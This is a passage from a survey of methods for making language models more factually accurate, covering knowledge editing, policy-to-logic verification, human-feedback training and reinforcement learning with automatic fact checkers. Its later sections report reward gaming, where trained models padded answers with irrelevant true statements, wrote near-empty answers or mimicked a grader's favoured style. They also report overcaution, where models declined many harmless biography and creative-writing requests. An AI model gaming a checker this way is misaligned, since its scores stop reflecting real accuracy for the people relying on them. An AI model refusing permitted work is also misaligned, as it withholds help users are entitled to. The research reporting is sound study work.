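One way to update the consequences of an edited fact is to list them. The method in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) scored 9.4% higher than the best competing method on questions that take two to four steps to answer, but every method in that test received the linked facts that also had to change. In practice, a person or another program would have to work those out first. MEMIT needs separate edits even for two wordings of the same fact, such as "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook".

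Storing new facts as text avoids much of this work, because the model can work out what follows from them as it reads. In Ren and colleagues' tests on a reasoning model, AlphaEdit scored 7.6 out of 100 on facts that follow from an edit, while a simple system that retrieves stored text scored 45.3. Retrieval makes each answer slower, but editing seems hard to justify when accuracy matters more than speed.

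### Rules of conduct

Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind built in 2022, had 23 written rules. Most concerned harm or pretence, such as threats, medical advice and claims to be human. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how each rater received one rule and tried to make Sparrow break it. DeepMind trained Sparrow using the raters' verdicts and a preference model. In the final test, Sparrow broke a rule in 8% of such conversations.

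DeepMind assessed Sparrow's factual answers separately from that figure, which is not a rate of factual errors. Sparrow could search the web, and raters judged its answers both plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. The written rules contained no facts about the world, so Sparrow had to get them from its training or from the search results.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) had even less to do with facts. People wrote short statements about how a model should handle unsafe requests, for example that a refusal contains a brief apology or does not judge the user. A language model decided which statements were true of each answer, and the results became part of the reward in reinforcement learning. This method scored 97.1 on a measure that combined avoiding unsafe answers with not refusing harmless requests, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback. This suggests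 that written rules can replace many human labels when a language model can check them by reading only the answer. Checking a fact, such as the university named in a biography, requires other information.

### Turning a policy into logic

In some fields, a written rule determines whether an answer is true. For example, an airline's policy determines what refund a passenger is entitled to. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service for such cases called Automated Reasoning checks. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced that the service was generally available.

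Language models first translate a policy document into variables and logical rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses an example about parental leave:

(isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12) ⇒ eligibleForParentalLeave

Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months' tenure asks whether he can take parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. Language models translate the question into isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the answer into eligibleForParentalLeave = true. A solver, a program that works out what follows from logical formulas, then checks these against the rule. The answer is "valid" because it necessarily follows from the rule and the facts in the question. An answer that contradicts the rules is "invalid", and one that could be true or false is "satisfiable".

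Small gaps in a policy can let wrong answers through. If the employee had worked for only six months and the chatbot still said yes, this rule alone would not make the answer invalid. The rule makes some employees eligible but doesn't make everyone else ineligible, so someone would have to add a rule that does.

The solver can catch errors that a language model misses. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes a park whose admission policy has discounts, fees, taxes and credits. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can get in, and a chatbot says no. Her normal price is $35.75, but she could pay about $35.34 by buying credits first. Two Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer, while the solver found the cheaper option.

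### What "99%" measures

To guard against mistranslation, the service has three language models translate each answer separately, and by default it gives a verdict only if all three agree. An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, report 99.4% "soundness", the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. They tested 563 answers three times each, a total of 1,689 decisions.

| Checker | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Incorrect answers approved (of 558) | Soundness |
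|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |
| Three language models that must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares a model's answers with each other | 976 | 118 | 93.0% |
| A checker that rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The hypothetical case in the last row shows why soundness can't be the only measure. The AWS service approved only 15% of the correct answers, and 5.6% of the answers it approved were wrong. Its ordinary accuracy was 42.4%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, but argue that in regulated industries a wrong approval does far more harm than a needless referral to a human. That is reasonable for a bank, but a customer who reads "99% verification accuracy" may not expect the service to withhold approval from most correct answers.

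The service can also send its findings back to the chatbot. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers the service rated valid from 9% to 46%. Because the service itself rated the answers, this is not independent evidence that they improved.

### Who checks the translation, and what it leaves out

The policies in the main test had no human review. In a separate case study, people spent several hours correcting the translation of Ryanair's refund policy. Approvals of correct answers rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and approvals of incorrect answers fell from 2 to 0 out of 18. The test was small, and the reviewers had already used some of its questions while making corrections.

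Review is optional and falls to the customer. AWS provides a report that links each rule to sentences in the document, to help staff who can't read logic. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes software that changes the policy until it passes the customer's tests. People then write test questions instead of correcting rules, and a mistake that no test covers can remain. Nobody reviews the translation of each answer. The system relies instead on agreement among three models, although they could all make the same mistake.

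A "valid" verdict covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The answer might pass if no variable records whether a note is genuine. The service works only in English, has difficulty with some arithmetic, and reports problems without blocking the answer. AWS also says that automated reasoning is unsuitable for ambiguous situations and subjective decisions. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) supports this with results from a different system. Formal logic significantly improved results on objective policies, and the language model generated far less text, but it helped little on subjective policies because the system made errors when extracting information from the input.

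### Rubrics as written rules

When conditions are too imprecise to write as logical rules, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader, usually a language model, uses to score an answer. A rubric for the chemist's biography might give two points for the right university and subtract one for each invented prize. The grader can check the university against the rubric, which names it, but has to find out which prizes are real.

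Detailed rubrics take a lot of expert work. For HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 conversations. Criteria about one patient's symptoms are of little use for another patient, so the work grows with the number of questions, much as Cyc's did.

Language models can write the criteria instead, but they can't supply an answer they don't know. Without a document or a reference answer, a model could write a criterion that requires "the correct university" but could not name the university. People then supply the references and check the criteria rather than write them. If the rubric also provides the reward in training, an error in it teaches the model to repeat the error.

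In *interwhen* (2026), a language model reads a policy and writes a program to check each rule. It can also write a formal specification and a proof that the program meets that specification. But the model derives the specification from the policy too, so the proof can hold even if the model misread the policy.

### The case for rules and the case against

Lenat and Marcus argue for explicit rules. Cyc can show every step behind an answer and the source of each premise, so a person who disagrees can find the faulty premise and correct it. A language model's parameters provide no comparable record. Rules are also exact. Once someone has fixed the 12-month condition for parental leave, the solver applies it the same way every time. These advantages are greatest in a narrow field with a single authoritative text, where a few hours of review can serve thousands of questions.

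Outside such fields, the work grows quickly. People have to enter facts one by one and add exceptions to general rules, and both facts and rules become outdated. Valid reasoning can also reach a false conclusion if a premise is false, and even in Cyc most premises hold only by default. Lenat and Marcus themselves conclude that a trustworthy system would have to combine logic with language models, so that each could check the other.

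Writing a rule down can also expose an unsettled question. Under Ryanair's policy, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if their flight is at least five hours late. The policy doesn't make clear whether this includes people who took the flight anyway, and only the airline can decide that.

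## Training experiments with human labels

People can often tell which of two biographies is better even if they could not write a rule for a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains models on many such judgements. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, and began applying it to language models around 2019.

### From one comparison to a trained model

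The training usually has three stages:

1. People write example answers, called demonstrations, and the base model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to the same question, and raters say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a preference model, which is typically a copy of the language model altered to output a single number, the score r, instead of text.
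3. The language model answers new questions, and the preference model's scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, gives a real comparison from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on chatbots. When a person asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources because political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer.

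Suppose the preference model gives the Zuma answer a score of 0.2 and the Ramaphosa answer 1.2. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the scores. That probability is σ(difference), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), so a difference of 1 means 73%. Training minimizes the loss

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

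which is 0.31 here. With the two scores swapped, the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Training would then push the scores apart about 2.7 times as hard.

The label does not record why the rater chose the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious. A preference model may learn to reward any of these qualities. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested this by swapping some of the "preferred" and "rejected" labels in a training set. With half swapped, the labels carried no information, yet the preference model still tended to score longer answers higher. The correlation between length and score was 0.39, compared with 0.16 when it was trained on correct labels.

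To limit reward exploitation in the third stage, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

reward = r − β log(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to the answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set β to 0.02 when they trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models. If training had made the Ramaphosa answer 1,000 times as probable, the penalty would be 0.14 and the reward would fall from 1.2 to 1.06. Raters gave poor marks to models trained without a penalty and to models trained with a penalty 100 times as strong.

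Direct preference optimization removes the separate preference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result. The model that best balances score against drift gives each answer a probability proportional to p_start × exp(r/β). Solving this for r gives β log(p_new / p_start), plus a term that depends only on the question. The term cancels when two answers to the same question are compared, which leaves the loss

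−log σ(β log(p_new / p_start for the preferred answer) − β log(p_new / p_start for the rejected answer))

With direct preference optimization, developers train a model directly on raters' comparisons, without generating new answers during training. This saves computing and engineering work, but people still have to make the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on the sentiment of film reviews, on summaries and on dialogue, not on factual accuracy.

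### InstructGPT, WebGPT and GopherCite

Three early systems established the use of human comparisons to train models to answer questions. InstructGPT was conceived first, but it answered without looking anything up. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-based web browser. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained DeepMind's Gopher model to quote a web page, and called the result GopherCite. All three systems were tested on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to draw answers based on common misconceptions.

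| System | Raters | Human labels | Compared with | Result on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors | Demonstrations for 13,000 prompts, rankings for 33,000 | GPT-3 | Invented content in 21% of answers to tasks with a source text, down from 41% |
| WebGPT | At least 35 contractors | About 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons | GPT-3 without a browser | TruthfulQA: 75% true, 54% true and informative, both better than GPT-3 |
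| GopherCite | Contractors who agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of test items | 33,242 compared pairs | Gopher without search | TruthfulQA: 22.2% true and informative, up from 21.2% |

InstructGPT's fall from 41% to 21% concerns faithfulness to a source text, and the evidence on truth is more mixed. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, an automatic grader rated 25% of the largest GPT-3 model's TruthfulQA answers true and informative. Training on demonstrations raised this only to 27%, but the full method, which also uses comparisons, raised it to 69%. When the prompt also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the full method raised the share only from 24% to 32%. Ouyang and colleagues also had people grade the answers, and described the improvement in those grades as "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse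 than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

The raters' instructions may have limited the gain. Raters were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness during training, and this order was reversed only for the final evaluation. They were also told to generally skip tasks that required expertise they lacked, so specialist subjects probably received fewer labels. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT learned to hedge too much because they had told raters to reward humility. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

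### Why the models had to show quotations

A rater who compares two biographies of the soil chemist has to find out where she earned her doctorate, or guess. Nakano and colleagues found that raters struggled to spot subtle invented details. WebGPT therefore collected passages while it browsed and cited them in its answer. GopherCite printed one exact quotation next to its claim. If the claim names a university and the quotation comes from her staff page, the rater only needs to judge whether the quotation supports the claim, which takes no knowledge of soil science. Different raters are also more likely to agree.

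GopherCite's raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, the results were as follows:

| How the system produced its answer | Plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| One answer, after training on examples that raters had approved | 36% |
| One answer, after reinforcement learning as well | 46% |
| The best of 16 answers, chosen by the preference model | 67% |

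The margins of error are about seven points. On 115 questions with short answers, choosing the best of 64 answers raised the figure from 50% to 80%, close to the 84% for human-written answers. WebGPT showed the same pattern, with raters preferring its best-of-64 answers to single answers 68% of the time, but preferring the answers of a model trained with reinforcement learning to single answers only 58% of the time. The preference model was thus more useful for choosing among answers than for further training, although choosing requires more computing for every question.

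Raters sometimes approved false answers. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters accepted the answer as plausible and supported. Few pages state that the drink doesn't make people grow wings, so GopherCite had little to quote in support of a true answer. Compared with plain Gopher, GopherCite gave informative answers to more TruthfulQA questions (97% against 82%) but true answers to fewer (22% against 31%).

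WebGPT did much better on the same test, perhaps because its raters were told to value trustworthy sources. GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned. But the two systems also differed in base model and search engine, so this comparison can't show whether the instructions made the difference. Nakano and colleagues warn that even WebGPT's method rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, which may not fairly represent the evidence.

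### Sentences, demonstrations, experts and users

Comparing two long answers gives little information about which claims in them are wrong. If two biographies of a chemist both name the wrong university, the rater still has to prefer one, and the preference model receives no sign of the shared error. Labelling each claim separately would record the error, and would give twenty labels instead of one for an answer with twenty claims. Min and colleagues collected labels for individual claims, but to measure errors rather than to train a model. GopherCite's raters marked whole answers as supported or not, and its preference model learned to predict both these marks and the raters' preferences.

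Demonstrations take more work per example because somebody has to write the answer. Menick and colleagues avoided most of this writing by having Gopher generate tens of thousands of candidate answers from a few examples. Raters then picked out the good ones, which gave a first training set of about 5,000 answers.

Some answers need an expert to check them. A layperson can check whether a quotation mentions a drug dose but may not notice that the dose is dangerous for a patient with kidney disease. Physicians from 60 countries wrote the criteria for OpenAI's HealthBench, which show the kind of judgement that general raters could not have supplied. HealthBench is a test rather than a training set, and its criteria cover more than facts. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, reports that the best models doubled their average score on the test within a year, but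 that their performance still dropped by a third in the worst cases.

Users provide ratings for free, but someone who asks where a chemist studied usually can't tell whether the answer is right. Users may also disagree about what truthfulness means. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 written responses from PRISM participants in 75 countries. In 49% of the responses, participants asked for truthfulness, but they defined it in different ways, which a single preference model is unlikely to capture.

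### When demonstrations contain facts the model does not know

A careful person writing a demonstration answer about the soil chemist will look up her university. The model trained to imitate that answer has no source to check. It may learn the fact, but it may also learn to name a university whenever someone asks for one.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied the share of training questions whose answers the model did not already know. The model learned the new facts more slowly than examples that matched its knowledge. As it learned them, its tendency to give false answers about things it had previously known rose linearly. Stopping the training early or filtering out the unfamiliar facts reduced this effect.

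In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in newer models. They counted a fact as known if the model consistently answered correctly under several prompts, and as new if it never answered correctly. They then trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 new facts, and tested it on known facts that were not in the training set.

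| Training | New facts learned | Other known facts still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | None included | 96% |
| Known and new facts | 95% | 78% |
| Known and new facts, changing only the attention layers | 1% | 93% |
| Known and new facts, with self-distillation | About 93% or more | 91% |

Changing only the attention layers, which pass information between words, preserved the feed-forward layers, where models seem to store many facts. In self-distillation, the researchers first trained the model briefly on known facts and kept a frozen copy. They then penalized the model for predicting words differently from the copy, much like the drift penalty in reinforcement learning.

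The effect was smaller with ordinary training data. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, standard training lowered accuracy on known facts from 82% to 79.5%. Self-distillation raised it to 85%, and the model followed instructions slightly better.

Kaplan and colleagues also studied the cause. After a model learned that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, learning even a million new facts did almost no damage. This suggests that the mistakes happen because new facts interfere with similar old ones, not because the model runs out of room. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes related earlier evidence that models trained on new facts became more likely to produce names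 from the training answers, even in irrelevant contexts.

Interference explains why a model forgets facts, but a model can also learn to guess. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy for guessing on 3,468 crowd-written conversations. A second language model wrote five questions about each factual claim in the human answers, and the base model answered each question twice. A claim stayed if at least two questions had an answer that agreed with it and no more than two had an answer that contradicted it. About 79% of the claims passed. The second model then rewrote each answer without the claims that failed, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

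This raised the share of supported claims from 36% to 56% on a test that asked for biographies of 500 people. But the number of people the model declined to describe rose from 4 to 252, and the number of supported claims fell by half, so much of the improvement came from saying less. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts on a test of following instructions, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing.

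A second experiment varied only the share of known claims in the training answers. All three versions were trained on the same number of refusals.

| Known claims, as a share of factual claims in training | Supported claims in biographies | People the model declined to describe (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 214 |
| 50% | 40% | 13 |
| 0% | 39% | 4 |

The same 302 examples of refusing taught the model to abstain when its other training examples contained only claims it knew, but not when they included unfamiliar ones. This fits the habit explanation better than the interference explanation. The versions with 50% and 0% known claims performed almost identically, so removing only some of the unfamiliar claims may achieve little. But Becker and colleagues ran this test on one base model, and the training answers with fewer known claims were also shorter.

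### The human share of newer training

More demonstrations alone do not seem to be enough to reduce factual errors. When Becker and colleagues trained the same base model on Tülu 3, a much larger set of examples, 34% of its biographical claims were supported, compared with 36% when it was trained on the small crowd-written set.

Later stages of training may matter more. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, published a version after each stage. In tests by Becker and colleagues, 31% of the model's biographical claims were supported after it had learned from example answers. This rose to 46% after direct preference optimization and 52% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Refusals also rose, from 9 to 200 and then 229. On a broader test of 500 people, places and other subjects, the share of supported claims barely changed (78%, 77% and 78%).

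These figures do not show that human raters caused the improvement. Direct preference optimization works the same way when a language model makes the comparisons. In the rewriting experiment, people had written the original answers, but software chose which claims to keep. In this kind of work, people increasingly supply the material and set the standard, while software does more of the judging.

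### Labels, base models and search

Ouyang and colleagues note that a model's behaviour depends on the base model, the training data and the training method. Their experiment held the base model fixed, so it shows that human labels changed GPT-3, but not how much the same labels would change a stronger model. Raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size, even though it was the one InstructGPT model whose truthfulness had not improved. Training can therefore make raters prefer a model without making it more factually accurate.

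In GopherCite, larger versions of Gopher did clearly better when the same preference model chose the answers, which is some evidence that the base model contributed to the results. Search also contributed. On questions that called for an explanation, Gopher scored 42% with search results and a few examples in its prompt, before any training on human labels. The version trained on approved examples scored 36% when it gave a single answer, a difference within the margin of error. WebGPT's advantage over plain GPT-3 on TruthfulQA likewise combines the effects of browsing, demonstrations and comparisons.

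The official chat version of the Qwen model that Becker and colleagues used had 60% of its biographical claims supported, more than any version they trained. However, it had gone through more training stages on different data, and its training data may have included the test questions.

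## Training experiments with automatic checkers

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model writes during training. Even a small experiment, with 4,000 questions and four answers to each, produces 16,000 answers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) note in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* that professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one short biography. At that rate, people would need 2,400 hours to score the answers, and a second training run would need new scores. Researchers have therefore tried using software instead of human raters.

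### What a checker consults

| The checker consults | How it works | What people still supply | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact test | Compares the answer with a reference answer, runs a program's tests or verifies a formal proof | Reference answers, tests or formal statements | Passes a right answer reached through false reasoning |
| Retrieved documents | Compares each claim with passages about the subject | The documents | Rejects true claims that no document mentions |
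| Corpus statistics | Counts how often two names occur close together in a large body of text | The text | Approves false claims about familiar pairs |
| The model itself | Measures agreement between repeated answers, or reads the model's internal activations | Nothing for agreement; labelled examples for activations | Approves errors the model is sure of |

Exact tests are the most reliable, but they only work on questions with one right answer. Several of the methods below use an exact test to score the final answer and another kind of checker to score the text that leads up to it.

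### Splitting a biography into claims

Most checkers that consult documents follow the design of FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. The soil chemist's biography includes the sentence "Born in Leeds in 1931, she earned her doctorate at Wageningen."

1. A language model splits the sentence into three claims, about her birthplace, her birth year and her doctorate.
2. Software fetches passages about her from a chosen source, which was Wikipedia in the original version.
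3. A second model compares each claim with the passages and labels it supported or not supported.
4. The score is claim precision. If only the university is wrong, this sentence scores 2/3.

A model's overall FActScore is its average score over the prompts it responds to. Because refusals are not counted, a model could score well by answering only prompts about very famous people.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind this calculation: whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, every claim matters equally, and the source never contradicts itself. The second is hard to accept for biographies, because an invented criminal conviction would count no more than a wrong birth month.

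### From scores to training pairs

Tian and colleagues used these scores in place of the raters in direct preference optimization. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people and scored them all with FActScore. In each pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the higher score was preferred, and ties were dropped. Three biographies of the chemist with scores of 75%, 60% and 75% would therefore give two pairs. Ten biographies give up to 45 pairs, so 296 people give up to 13,320. *FLAME* (2024) built its pairs the same way from 4,950 biographies.

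For people outside the training set, the trained model's error rate was 58% lower than that of Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences. On medical questions it was 40% lower. Of the methods compared, only this training both increased the number of correct statements and reduced the number of incorrect ones. However, FActScore was used both to choose the training pairs and to grade the final test, so the test could not show whether the model had learned to exploit a weakness in FActScore.

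A second version scored claims using only the model's own answers. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as where the chemist earned her doctorate, and the model answered it 20 times. If the most common answer came up 14 times, the claim scored 0.7. The score measures how consistently the model gives its most common answer, which may not be the one in the biography. The questions also have to be specific. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could draw the answer "basketball", so the question has to ask for an instrument. This version narrowly failed to improve both counts at once, which is a good result for a method that needs no documents.

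As with raters' comparisons, the preferred biography may contain false sentences, and training makes the model more likely to produce those too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by labelling each sentence as correct or incorrect, so that the model learns only from the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer.

### Scoring answers while the model trains

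Pairs collected before training also go out of date, because they show the old model's errors and not those of the model it is becoming. In live training, the checker scores new answers at every step. The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and each is judged against the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

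The reward for each of the four biographies of the chemist is the share of its claims that are supported. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.106.

| Biography | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +1.41 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 |
| C | 0.75 | 0 |
| D | 0.60 | −1.41 |

Training then makes every word of A more likely and every word of D less likely. Each update can change the probabilities only by a limited amount, and usually a penalty also discourages drifting from the starting model. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for a second large model to estimate how good an average answer would be.

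The division can magnify small reward differences that could easily be checker mistakes. Four biographies with rewards of 0.76, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.74 would get exactly the same advantages as A to D. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a Meta study, leaves the division out, so A and D would get +0.15 and −0.15.

### Does training for reasoning increase errors?

Developers first used this kind of training mainly for mathematics and programming, where exact tests are easy to run. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025), later published as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, compared six ordinary models with reasoning models on three tests of factual accuracy. The reasoning models did worse throughout. On TruthfulQA, 53.0% of DeepSeek-V3's answers were truthful, compared with 45.2% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 36.7%, while its reasoning counterpart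 scored 6.9%.

But in four of the six pairs, including that Qwen pair, the reasoning model had learned by imitating R1's answers rather than through reinforcement learning. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that models generally made fewer errors after training on examples followed by reinforcement learning. They made more errors after imitation alone, or after reinforcement learning without the examples. The Meta study, however, found that R1's long answers had a lower share of supported claims than V3's (45% against 55%).

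A training experiment gives cleaner evidence because each comparison starts from the same model. In *FARCA*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, on mathematics problems alone. The average score on four factual tests fell from 17.9 to 9.7 for Qwen and from 13.5 to 7.4 for Llama. When the training also included factual questions with reference answers, the averages rose to 23.2 and 18.0. The choice of questions can therefore matter more than whether a model goes through reinforcement learning.

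Li and Ng offer a mathematical explanation for the damage. If only right answers earn a reward, a model learns almost nothing from questions it usually gets wrong. When it is right 1% of the time, all eight answers in a group are wrong in 92% of cases. A model that always gives the same wrong answer also receives no signal to change. These two points explain why training might stall. Their third point, that the model has to keep trying varied answers to find a rewarded one, could explain why it states more falsehoods than before, but the proof does not establish the size of that effect.

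The training method FSPO checks each sentence of the reasoning against Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is added to the score for the final answer. When a sentence's score and the answer's advantage have opposite signs, FSPO also reverses the sign of the advantage for the words in that sentence. If a biography has an advantage of +1.41 but one sentence names the wrong university, the words in that sentence get −1.41.

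Li and Ng trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. The base version of Qwen improved from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, and from 48.0% to 83.0% on a test of choosing between a correct and a false answer. Its mathematics scores also rose. Training on 4,000 or 8,000 factual questions brought no further gain.

FSPO also beat training on final answers alone in its developers' own comparison, but Xie and colleagues found the opposite with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. It averaged 20.0 on the factual tests when trained with FSPO and 23.2 when trained with answer scores alone. The difference in model size may partly explain the conflicting results.

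### How a model exploited a precision reward

Long answers usually have no reference answer to compare with, so the Meta researchers used VeriScore, a checker like FActScore that extracts only verifiable claims and searches Google. It took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for live training. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel on 32 high-end processors used only for checking. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured a similar speedup for FActScore, from 198 seconds to 11, but each answer still needed about 52 searches.

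With F supported claims out of T, the reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* is

F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·(1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term is nearly precision. The added 1 in the denominator penalizes very short answers, so "She was a chemist" would score 1/2, while the twenty-claim biography would score 15/21, or 0.71. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance.

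The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations of these terms and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
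| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The second reward looks best on precision and detail, but the win rate shows a problem. The model had learned to add true general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then filled the rest of its answer with correct facts about immigration law.

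The relevance term largely solved this problem and lowered precision by less than two points. Direct preference optimization with the same checker reached similar precision (67.8%), but its win rate was only 37.8%. The researchers used different models for checking in training and in the final test, so the trained model is less likely to have merely learned the quirks of one checker. However, both checkers were versions of VeriScore, and no person checked the answers.

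### A reward only for answers with no error found

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) simplified the reward to 1 or 0 in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters compares the whole answer with retrieved web passages. The answer gets 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Because the model does not split the answer into claims, checking was two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

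An answer with one wrong date gets no reward, but a claim that no passage mentions isn't penalized. The passages come from up to ten web pages that the researchers collected for each question in advance. They discarded questions with fewer than three pages, so a question about a little-known soil chemist would probably have been left out of the training set.

The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B. The last column is the model's score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges how helpful the answers are.

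| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers, share of all questions | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Direct preference optimization | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Graded reward (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so nearly all the dropped claims were unsupported. This is much better than the usual result, where a model becomes more precise by giving less detail. On short questions, much of the gain came from the model declining to answer, because "I don't know" contains no errors and so receives the full reward.

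On long answers, the all-or-nothing reward was only about three points better than the graded one. The main difference was in helpfulness, but that comparison may be unfair because the graded reward appears to have had no relevance term. The Meta model's win rate had also dropped without one.

Models can exploit the all-or-nothing reward too. When the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak, the model wrote very short answers that contained little information and so few errors. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

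Chen and colleagues also tested what made the reward work. Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no score with a cut-off of 0.5 still hurt helpfulness. So did a graded score based only on contradictions, because the model wrote correct but less relevant statements. A rating from 0 to 10 by the same 32-billion-parameter checker encouraged the model to write in a style that the checker scored highly. The benefit therefore seems to depend on using both a yes-or-no score and a check of the whole answer.

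### KnowRL and the effect of the answer score

When a reward has several parts, a reduction in errors may come from a part other than the checker. In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models. GPT-4o-mini split the reasoning into claims and checked them against a knowledge base, and the share of supported claims was one part of the reward. Another part gave 2 points for a right final answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer.

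Training reduced the share of wrong answers given by the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 78.0% to 57.7% on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Refusals doubled, from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model made fewer errors because it answered fewer questions, and it got five right both before and after training.

The paper's tests of the separate parts suggest that the answer score caused most of this effect. All versions below also had a small reward for correct formatting.

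| Reward | Wrong on SimpleQA | Wrong on ChineseSimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting only | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| With supported claims | 80.7% | 75.3% |
| With answer score | 60.7% | 41.0% |
| With both | 57.7% | 58.3% |

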